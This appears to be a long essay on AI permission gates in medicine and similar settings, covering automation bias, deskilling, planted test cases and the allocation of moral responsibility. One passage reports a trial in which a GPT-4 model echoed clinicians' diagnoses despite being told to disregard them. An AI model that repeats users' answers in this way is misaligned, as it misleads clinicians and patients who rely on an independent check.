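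If the initiator relaxes and misses 30 per cent, the result is 3 per cent. That is still better than the initiator's original 5 per cent, but six times what the owner expected. With $m'$ for the relaxed miss rate, the pair does worse than the person alone when

$$m'g > m, \quad \text{or} \quad m' > \frac{m}{g}$$

Here the break-even point is 0.05/0.10, or 50 per cent. For a more careful initiator, who misses only 1 per cent of errors alone, it is 10 per cent. A mediocre gate can therefore do the most damage to the work of the most careful people. But if the gate misses a smaller share of errors than the person does alone, the pair cannot do worse than the person alone, even if the person stops checking entirely.

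The multiplication is too optimistic if the initiator and the gate tend to miss the same errors. A mistyped body weight can mislead both, and a newly discovered drug interaction may be missing from both the doctor's memory and the software's tables. The share that gets through is then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{initiator misses}) \times P(\text{gate misses} \mid \text{initiator misses})$$

Suppose the doctor misses 50 of 1,000 harmful errors and the gate misses 100. If the misses were independent, about 5 errors would get past both. If 30 do instead, the combined miss rate is 3 per cent even when the doctor stays fully alert. A doctor who relaxes also begins to miss some of the other 950 errors, and the gate misses 70 of those 950. The table assumes that the doctor's extra misses are random.

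| Initiator's miss rate | Gets past both, independent misses | Gets past both, correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

When the doctor's and the gate's misses are correlated, the pair does worse than the careful doctor alone once the doctor's miss rate passes about 32 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the misses are uncorrelated. In the last row, the doctor has stopped checking, so the result depends only on the gate's accuracy.

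Language models can add to the correlation by repeating what a person has told them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave American clinicians a version of GPT-4 set up to work through diagnoses with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the model had seen them first, and 3 per cent when it had not. The researchers had told the model to disregard the clinician's answer.

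This matters for permission gates because a gate normally sees the action it is checking. An owner could instead have the model draw up its own plan from the patient's notes before it sees the doctor's order, then compare the two. That would not remove errors caused by mistakes in the notes, such as the mistyped weight.

### When it makes sense to relax

Alberdi and colleagues consider it too simple to blame omission errors on complacency, as writers often do. They cite the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that the word blames the operator when the design may be at fault. They also describe ways these errors can happen without excessive trust. A computer that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram may produce so many false marks that the radiologist runs out of time to search the rest of the image. A radiologist may also need stronger suspicion to recall a patient when the computer has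 marked nothing. In Alberdi and colleagues' own study of such a tool, some mammogram readers did worse with it even though they said they distrusted it.

Checking less can be the right decision. Suppose 2 per cent of orders are harmful, each harmful order that gets through causes a loss of 1,000 units, and careful checking takes time worth 1 unit per order and cuts the doctor's miss rate from 30 to 5 per cent. Without a gate, careful checking prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 5 units per order, so it is worthwhile. With a gate that independently catches 90 per cent of harmful orders, it prevents only 0.5 units, which is less than the value of the time it takes. The total loss per order, including checking time, is 2 units for a careful doctor alone, 1.1 for a careful doctor with the gate and 0.6 for a relaxed doctor with the gate.

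Reduced care becomes a problem when people relax equally about every type of error. If the gate misses 60 per cent of one type, checking carefully for that type costs 1 and prevents a loss of 3. Initiators therefore need to know which errors the gate can catch, but they can't learn this from a single approval of the whole order.

### Experiments with missed and false alerts

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka's NASA report gives its details. Eighty students used a flight simulator, where they had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce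 six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On average, those who had the aid thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. People can therefore depend on a machine even when they underestimate its accuracy. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

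The simulator's aid was advisory, since students could act whether or not it prompted them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested a system much closer to a permission gate. In the experiment, 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study prescribed for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that would harm them. When an alert appeared, the student had to remove the drug or give a reason for overriding the alert, which made it a soft stop. Students were told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

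Without alerts, students missed the harmful drug in 49.1 per cent of cases. They missed it in 8.3 per cent when an alert correctly flagged it, and in 77.8 per cent when the software was on but failed to flag it. A false alert led them to leave out a safe drug in 64.3 per cent of cases, compared with 7.4 per cent without alerts. Interrupting the students or giving them more complicated cases made no significant difference.

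The share of harmful drugs that students would miss with a gate that fails to flag a share $g$ is

$$0.083(1-g) + 0.778g$$

This reaches 49.1 per cent when $g$ is about 59 per cent. On these figures, the students would miss fewer harmful drugs with a gate than without one even if it failed to flag half of them, mainly because they missed so many alone. For doctors who missed only 15 per cent unaided but responded to the software in the same way, the break-even point would be about 10 per cent. False alerts would lower both break-even points, because leaving out a safe drug also does harm.

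The study's design probably exaggerates the effect of a missing alert, because whenever the software failed to flag the harmful drug, it also gave a false alert for a safe one. A student who had just removed the safe drug may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Most recent experiments have tested advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the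 suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

Experience clearly helped, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. Bad advice is being compared with good advice rather than no advice, so some of the difference may come from losing useful help.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller 2025 experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

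Language models can mislead doctors trained in AI too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

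Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with error-free ones. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed recommendations were worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals that suggests they can be, because diagnostic accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI support than without AI.

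Ordinary use of a language model produces fewer errors than these tests do. In the American trial, 43 clinicians answered cases alone and then revised their answers after reading the model's opinion. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### How far the advice studies apply to gates

Experiments on advice probably overstate how often a gate would lead someone to abandon a correct decision. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion while they were still deciding, whereas a doctor at a gate has already chosen a drug. But the risk remains, since students in the prescribing experiment gave up safe drugs after nearly two-thirds of false alerts.

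The advice studies may understate the danger of omission errors. A doctor can compare a wrong diagnosis on a screen with the patient's symptoms, but a missing alert gives no clue about where to look. The closest parallel is a 2026 study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, in which trainee radiologists rated mammograms again after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper calls this "passive reassurance".

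Machines also fail far more often in experiments than in practice. The software was wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of cases in several of these tests, while a gate may be wrong in one of every several hundred approvals. People who almost never see a failure have little reason to look for one, so they may rely on a real gate more than the experiments suggest.

The Kenyan clinics provide some reassuring evidence from a gate in daily use. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed between 45 and 50 per cent among those who did not. If the clinicians who saw the alerts had grown careless, their share should have risen. They seem instead to have learned what triggered an alert and avoided it. This measure cannot detect reduced care over matters that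 the model misses, but doctors who rated the records also found fewer errors overall in the group with the tool.

### Ignoring a machine that is right

People can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on up to six written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it would have done much better by copying its answers.

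Clinicians in the later Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues likewise ignored many red alerts whose advice reviewers considered sound. Seeing a machine fail may partly explain this. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even after seeing it do better than a person.

An owner who tries to reduce automation bias by making people more sceptical can therefore do harm. Suppose a prescription gate fails to flag 10 per cent of harmful drugs. At the response rates in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, prescribers would miss 8.3 per cent of the flagged drugs and 77.8 per cent of the unflagged ones, or about 15 per cent overall. Now suppose a campaign against blind trust lowers their miss rate on unflagged drugs to 49.1 per cent, the rate without the gate, but also makes them override 20 per cent of correct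 alerts. They would then miss about 23 per cent overall. Prescribers would catch more of the drugs the gate missed, but ignoring correct alerts would do more harm because the gate flags nine harmful drugs for every one it misses. A hard stop prevents such overrides, but it also enforces the gate's false alarms.

### Recording one's own judgement first

A common proposal is to have people write down their own answer before they see the machine's. Everett and colleagues' trial compared this with showing the model's opinion first. Clinicians scored 82 per cent when they answered first and 85 per cent when they saw the model's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75 per cent that clinicians scored with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than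 those who answered first.

The trial is weak evidence against having people write down their own answer before they see the model's, because the model was usually right and the trial included no planted errors. Writing down an answer first should help most when the model is wrong. It may also make people cling to their first answer when the model is right.

The order can serve as the initiator's recorded judgement at a gate, provided the initiator finishes it before seeing a verdict. Keeping this first version also lets the owner measure what the gate changes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used this design at two clinics in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Health workers drafted a care plan, saw a language model's feedback and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined the same patients and assessed both versions without knowing which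 was which. But people who know that a check is coming may put less effort into the draft, and comparing the two versions would then make the gate look better than it is.

### Training, reminders and a second person

Skitka's second experiment tested several simpler remedies on 144 students with a similar flight simulator. Some worked alone and some in pairs. Some were told they must verify the aid's directions, some saw the word "Verify" with every direction, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

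Only the training about the two errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Students who had it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Nothing reduced omission errors, which is discouraging for owners of permission gates, where omission is the main risk. The result for pairs also casts doubt on whether a second person will make up for the first one's reduced care. The second student had arithmetic problems to solve as well as instruments to watch, much as a pharmacist has other work besides checking a doctor's orders.

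Explanations are not a reliable remedy either. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from a machine-learning model. When the model's recommendations were wrong, simple and easily understood explanations were associated with a significant drop in the clinicians' accuracy.

### Planted test cases

Airports use software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. This method, called threat image projection, gives screeners regular practice at finding things that almost never appear. Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss a target. In a laboratory search task published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. In later experiments, short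 periods of frequent targets and feedback made people more willing to report rare ones, which reduced misses but increased false alarms.

Those experiments involved visual search without a gate, but a gate's owner can use planted cases for another purpose, to estimate the relaxed miss rate $m'$. This rate cannot be calculated from ordinary logs because nobody records an error that both the person and the gate missed. If staff miss 30 of 100 planted errors that the gate has let through, their true miss rate is probably between 21 and 40 per cent. That range is below the 50 per cent break-even point for independent misses if the gate misses 10 per cent of errors and staff missed 5 per cent before it was introduced. If the misses are correlated, as in the table, the staff's miss rate may already be too high.

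The planted errors need to resemble those that the gate misses, or the estimate will be too favourable. They are also harder to use with initiators than with reviewers. A hospital can add a fictitious order to a pharmacist's queue, but it cannot plant a mistake in an order that a doctor is writing. To test the doctor, it would have to put invented patients in the ordering software and make sure that no drug leaves the pharmacy.

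### Accountability for accuracy

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. These students made fewer omission and commission errors than the others. Such accountability is one of the few remedies that have reduced omission errors in an experiment.

Imposing accountability worked less well with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that it had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. Pilots already answer for their passengers' safety, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. Personality may also help explain the link with felt accountability, since a conscientious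 pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check.

How carefully people check also depends on what they are held accountable for. Penda's ranking of clinicians by unresolved red alerts gave them no reason to look for errors the software had missed. Scoring them on planted cases would give them a reason, especially if the cases included correct alerts, false alerts and harmful orders that triggered no alert.

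## Loss of skill among people whose actions are checked

Making people accountable may lead them to check more carefully, but this helps only if they know what to look for. A doctor who has worked with a prescription gate for years may miss a dangerous drug combination because they were not paying attention, have forgotten that it is dangerous, or trained with the gate and never learned that it is.

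Switching the gate off and telling the doctor would help separate these causes. A lapse of attention should mostly end once the doctor knows that nothing is checking the order. Faded knowledge takes practice to restore, and a doctor who never had the knowledge needs to be taught it. Medical writers call the loss of knowledge deskilling and the failure to acquire it never-skilling. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by the European Society for Organ Transplantation, uses both terms.

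### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can take away the practice that people need when it fails. Designers of industrial plants automate what they can and expect a human operator to take over when something goes wrong. But physical skills deteriorate without use, people recall knowledge less easily if they seldom need it, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results.

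Operators usually have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than usual when they have had the least practice. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants hid this problem because former manual operators ran them, and that later generations would lack that experience of manual control. She also pointed out that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never have to step in.

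### What a gate changes

A doctor whose orders an AI must approve still writes every order, whereas the operator of an automated plant mostly watches. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on precision medicine, describes a common worry that AI deprives clinicians of chances for repetition, correction and consolidation. A permission gate still allows repetition and mainly affects correction. Bainbridge notes that people controlling a process by hand often see the results within seconds and correct their own errors. A gate stops an error before it produces results that the person could learn from.

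How much learning a gate removes probably depends on how much people could see of the effects of their mistakes before it was introduced. A driver who drifts out of a lane hears a horn or feels the rumble strip, and loses that lesson if the car corrects the steering first. Doctors may never hear about the harm their orders cause, so a refusal from the gate could be their only feedback. These are inferences from research on other kinds of automation. Measuring the effect directly would require testing how well people catch their own errors before they start using a gate, then testing them again without it some years later.

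### Airline pilots

Pilots of modern airliners spend much of each flight supervising computers that steer and navigate. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with various systems switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience.

The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls mostly well, even though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

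The researchers also disabled the warnings for instrument failures and then introduced faults. When one altimeter gave a false reading, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their regular training did no better than the rest.

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which people who had stopped flying for four months showed a similar difference between manual and mental skills. Prescribing with a gate may follow the same pattern, because doctors keep practising writing orders while the gate takes over some of the work of noticing problems in them.

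The study of pilots had no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it cannot show that automation caused the errors. It is also hard to tell whether the errors came from faded skill or poor attention. Pilots who more often reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors. They may have lost the skill by not following what the computer did on earlier flights, as Casner and colleagues suggest, or they may have been distracted that day.

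### Colonoscopy without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

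In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

These results compare two periods, so something other than the AI may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but this adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused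 the fall.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent, although after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. Busier clinics, different patients, or doctors becoming less careful both with and without AI would explain why both figures were lower.

Even if the AI caused the fall, it may not have destroyed any skill. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may have got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks, and kept waiting on days when there were none. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused.

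A longer study at another centre, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline. It lasted three years and used more than 4,700 matched examinations, according to the October 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even in examinations without AI, while weaker ones neither improved significantly nor got worse. This study was also observational, and its team included developers of the AI system.

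There is little other evidence on clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Surveys such as *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* measure how specialists perceive the risk, not whether their skills have changed.

### Learning to program with AI

Experienced pilots and doctors had already acquired their skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help keeps people from acquiring a skill in the first place. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. The tasks used Trio, a software library that was new to all of them. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

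The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the available marks (the paper gives 17 per cent). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, and the AI group did not finish significantly faster. The typical participant with AI encountered one error message during the tasks, compared with three for the typical participant without it. Shen and Tamkin think the second group learned by resolving those errors unaided.

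Results varied with how people used the assistant. Seven participants who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent on the quiz, and four who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent. Four who repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code had the lowest average, 24 per cent. Their use was the most like a permission gate. These groups are tiny, and people who were already struggling may have asked for more checks.

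The experiment lasted about an hour, so it shows how much people learned in one session, not how their skills change over a career. An assistant that writes code also does far more of the work than a permission gate does.

### Refusals that teach

The programmers without AI had something like a gate. Python, the language they used, stops at certain mistakes and prints a message about the problem, and the programmer has to work out the correction. This suggests that a gate could teach people if it explained its refusals and left the correction to them. For example, a doctor would learn very little from "Order blocked", but would learn more from a message that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, because that reason also applies to other drugs.

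The effects of AI advice can last after the advice stops. Customer-support agents who had used a system that suggested replies handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they started using it, and the gain was larger after several months of use. The estimates were imprecise because outages were rare, and handling a chat quickly does not mean handling it well.

People may also learn to satisfy the gate without understanding the danger. The Kenyan clinicians who triggered fewer red alerts over time may have become better at examining patients, or they may have learned which boxes to fill in to avoid an alert. The drop in alerts cannot show how well they would do without the tool. False alarms are also a problem, because people learn something untrue when a gate gives a convincing explanation for a mistaken refusal.

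### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral judgement can also decline without practice. In her account, which draws on Aristotle, acting well takes skill in noticing what matters in a situation and deciding how to respond. People develop this skill by repeatedly making such decisions, so a technology that decides for them could leave them less skilled. She called this effect moral deskilling, and automated weapons were one of her examples. She also thought technology could improve moral skills if people designed and used it well.

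North Carolina limits first opioid prescriptions for acute pain to five days. If software enforces the limit as a hard stop, the doctor no longer has to decide whether a sixth day of pain relief is worth the added risk of addiction. A young doctor who has only worked under the limit may have little practice at that decision when treating a patient the rule does not cover. A soft stop, which the doctor can override by giving a reason, preserves more of the practice because the doctor still has to decide whether the patient is an exception.

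Vallor's claim is plausible but hard to test, because moral skill has no measure comparable to an adenoma count. People also practise moral judgement at home and in the rest of their work, and it is unclear how well that practice carries over to the decisions a gate checks. A gate that checks only for drug interactions probably has little effect on anyone's moral skill. Loss of skill is a greater concern with a weapon that detects hospitals and surrendering soldiers, because noticing them is a large part of what a soldier has to learn. That possible loss has to be weighed against the lives the weapon's checks would save.

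### When outages cancel the benefit

In the earlier example of reduced care, doctors missed 5 of every 100 harmful orders without a gate and 30 with one, and the gate missed 3 of those 30. Suppose part of the increase comes from lost skill. During an outage, the doctors know the gate is down and check more carefully, but they still miss 20. If the gate fails open, all 20 get through.

Let $f$ be the share of orders that doctors write during outages. The gate's benefit disappears when

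$$3(1-f) + 20f = 5, \quad \text{so} \quad f = \frac{5-3}{20-3} \approx 11.8\%$$

That is about 43 days a year. If the gate is down for 1 per cent of orders, an average of 3.17 harmful orders per 100 get through, which is well below 5. Loss of skill would therefore make outages more dangerous without making the gate a bad idea overall.

The break-even point is lower if errors do more harm during outages. An outage may be part of a wider computer failure that also overloads pharmacists and leaves doctors without patients' records. If each error then does five times the usual harm, with or without a gate, the break-even point falls to 2.6 per cent, or between nine and ten days a year.

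Skill also matters when the gate is running, because the doctor is the only protection against harmful orders the gate misses. The table shows what might happen as doctors who trained before the gate was introduced retire. It assumes that the gate always misses 10 per cent of harmful orders, independently of the doctor, and that errors do the same harm throughout.

| Doctors miss, gate on | Errors that get through, gate on | Errors that get through, outage | Break-even share of outages |
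|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 20% | 11.8% |
| 40% | 4% | 30% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% | 0% |

The last row is the break-even point found earlier, where the gate brings no benefit even if it never fails. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model in which workers gain skill through effort and lose it at a steady rate. In the model, AI assistance reduces workers' effort, so more assistance can lower long-run productivity even when the AI is fully reliable.

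### Practice without the gate

Several writers recommend switching AI off from time to time. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose periods of routine work or simulation without AI. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators briefly take manual control in each shift. These proposals are sensible, but they come without trials showing that they preserve skill.

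Switching off a gate during real work also exposes people to the errors it would have stopped. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 harmful orders a year and its gate is down 1 per cent of the time. With the figures in the first row of the table, about 63 harmful orders get through. If the hospital also turns the gate off for another 1 per cent of orders so that doctors can practise, and their miss rate without the gate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the total is still about 63, because the extra time without protection cancels the gain. If the practice also makes doctors more careful when the gate is on, so that they miss 25 per cent instead of 30, the total falls to 53.

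Having doctors work without the gate for 50 orders a year would probably teach them less than expected. If 2 per cent of a doctor's orders are harmful, those 50 would include only one harmful order on average, and the doctor might never find out about it. An hour of practice with invented patients could include 20 harmful orders, as many as 20 years of work without the gate at that rate, with immediate feedback and no danger to anyone. Two hours of this practice a year for 500 doctors would take 1,000 hours away from patients, roughly half of one full-time post.

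The content of the drills matters too. Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots who had practised instrument failures may have done no better because they had rehearsed only a few familiar ones. Bainbridge recommended using simulators to teach general strategies, with rare events known to the trainer but not the trainee. For a hospital, that means changing the errors in each drill and including some that the gate tends to miss.

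Periodic tests without the gate would show whether the drills work. A test of 20 cases is too short to judge one doctor reliably. If the hospital fails anyone who misses three or more, it will fail about 8 per cent of doctors whose true miss rate is 5 per cent and pass about 21 per cent of those whose rate is 20 per cent. Combining results from 50 doctors would be much more informative, provided the hospital ran the same kind of test before it installed the gate. People also try harder in a test, so good results show that they still have the skill but don't show whether they use it every day.

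How often people should be tested depends on the skill. US pilots are allowed to fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but not to fly by instruments after six months of inactivity. Casner and colleagues link this difference to evidence that cognitive skills fade faster than manual ones.

Trainees could practise and still have the gate's protection if they had to finish each order and mark anything doubtful before seeing the gate's decision. This would add time to every order and would not suit emergencies.

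Some skills may not be worth preserving in everyone. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over a task, clinicians can usefully focus on other work, as long as the institution keeps the abilities it needs when the tool is unavailable or wrong. A hospital might let most doctors forget the rarer drug interactions if its pharmacists still know them, but it would then need enough pharmacists on duty to check every order during an outage.

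## Moral responsibility and the shifting of blame

If a hospital lets its doctors forget the rarer drug interactions and a patient then dies of one, it seems unfair to put all the blame on the doctor who wrote the order. The doctor chose the drug, but the hospital decided what its doctors no longer needed to remember, and its gate let the order through.

### Control and knowledge

The two usual conditions for moral responsibility are control and knowledge. A person has control if they contributed to the harm and could have acted differently, and knowledge if they foresaw the harm or should have. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies similar conditions to people who supervise a drone. A supervisor is responsible for a crash only if they contributed to it and understood why it would happen and how to prevent it. Ignorance is not always an excuse. For example, a doctor who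 never looked up the dose is responsible for not looking it up.

The table applies the two conditions to the order for a blood thinner.

| What went wrong | Doctor (initiator) | Hospital (gate owner) | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | Chose the drug; could often have found the danger by checking | Set the threshold; knew that some harmful orders would pass | Built the model; should have tested for its weak points |
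| False block by a hard stop | Could not give the drug alone; may have known the refusal was wrong | Chose a hard stop; knew it would block some safe orders | Influenced how often the gate is wrong; knew nothing of this patient |
| Harm after an override | Had a choice and a warning | Decided who may override and how many false alerts doctors see | Designed the alert; may know how often it is wrong |
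| Gate failure | Control depends on the default; knowledge depends on whether anyone reported the outage | Chose the default and the backup | Should have found the defect, if testing could reveal it |

A false pass leaves the doctor with control but perhaps without knowledge. With a hard stop, the doctor may know that the refusal is wrong but be unable to give the drug. The doctor still has some control, because a call to a pharmacist might lift the stop, and a doctor who doesn't bother to call is partly responsible for the clot.

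A doctor who overrides an alert appears to meet both conditions. But if 3 per cent of the orders that trigger an alert are harmful, compared with 2 per cent of all orders, an alert adds almost nothing to the doctor's knowledge. A hospital that leaves such alerts in place is partly responsible when a doctor dismisses a correct one.

Unlike the doctor, the hospital knows about harm in aggregate. If doctors submit 2,000 harmful orders a year and the gate misses 10 per cent, the hospital can expect about 200 to get through, but it cannot say which. It therefore cannot claim to be surprised by a false pass. It may still have a good defence, since without the gate all 2,000 would have gone ahead.

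### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create responsibility gaps, harms for which nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, and an operator who follows the instructions knows what to expect. A learning machine can change its own rules while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either responsible for what it does.

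Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007 about weapons that select their own targets. If such a weapon commits what would be a war crime, the programmers did not intend it and may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes. The commander could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he thought using these weapons would be unethical.

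*When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) gives another reason for not blaming the machine. It argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can recognise the act as their own, which takes a self-awareness that AI systems lack. People may suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system, but only to prevent more harm.

A permission gate leaves less room for a responsibility gap than an autonomous weapon does, because a person started the action. If the gate passes a doctor's dangerous drug order, the doctor had control, and the remaining question is what the doctor should have known. Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap applies better when the gate wrongly blocks an order. If a learned model blocks a safe order for a reason nobody anticipated, and the doctor cannot override it, no person decided that this patient should go without the drug.

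The responsibility gap is narrower than it seems even for learned gates, because most of them stop learning before anyone relies on them, so the owner can test the same model that will screen real orders. An owner who has measured how often the gate wrongly refuses has foreseen this kind of harm, though not which patient it would affect. Someone therefore meets the knowledge condition unless the gate fails in a way that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

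### Answering for a gate without being at fault

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps with different causes. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain a decision to the people it affected, and in a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system don't know they have a duty to prevent harm, or aren't motivated to fulfil it.

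Closing one of these gaps may leave another open. If a bank's model can list the signals behind a refusal, staff can explain the refusal to the customer even if nobody was at fault. Dismissing a manager might satisfy people who want someone to blame, but the customer still would not know why the payment was refused.

Another reply is that whoever sets up a system must answer for it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for AI agents, such as one that handles a researcher's correspondence. They distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. An answerable person owes an explanation to those affected. That person might justify what happened by showing that it was not wrong, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse, such as ignorance that was nobody's fault. Blame is appropriate only if both defences fail.

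On this account, the person who set up the agent remains answerable even for harms they could not foresee. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier, when the person could have taken precautions against that type of harm. This reply is convincing when applied to gate owners. A hospital, for example, chooses to put its software between doctors and patients, and it can test the gate, set the threshold and plan for failures before the first order arrives.

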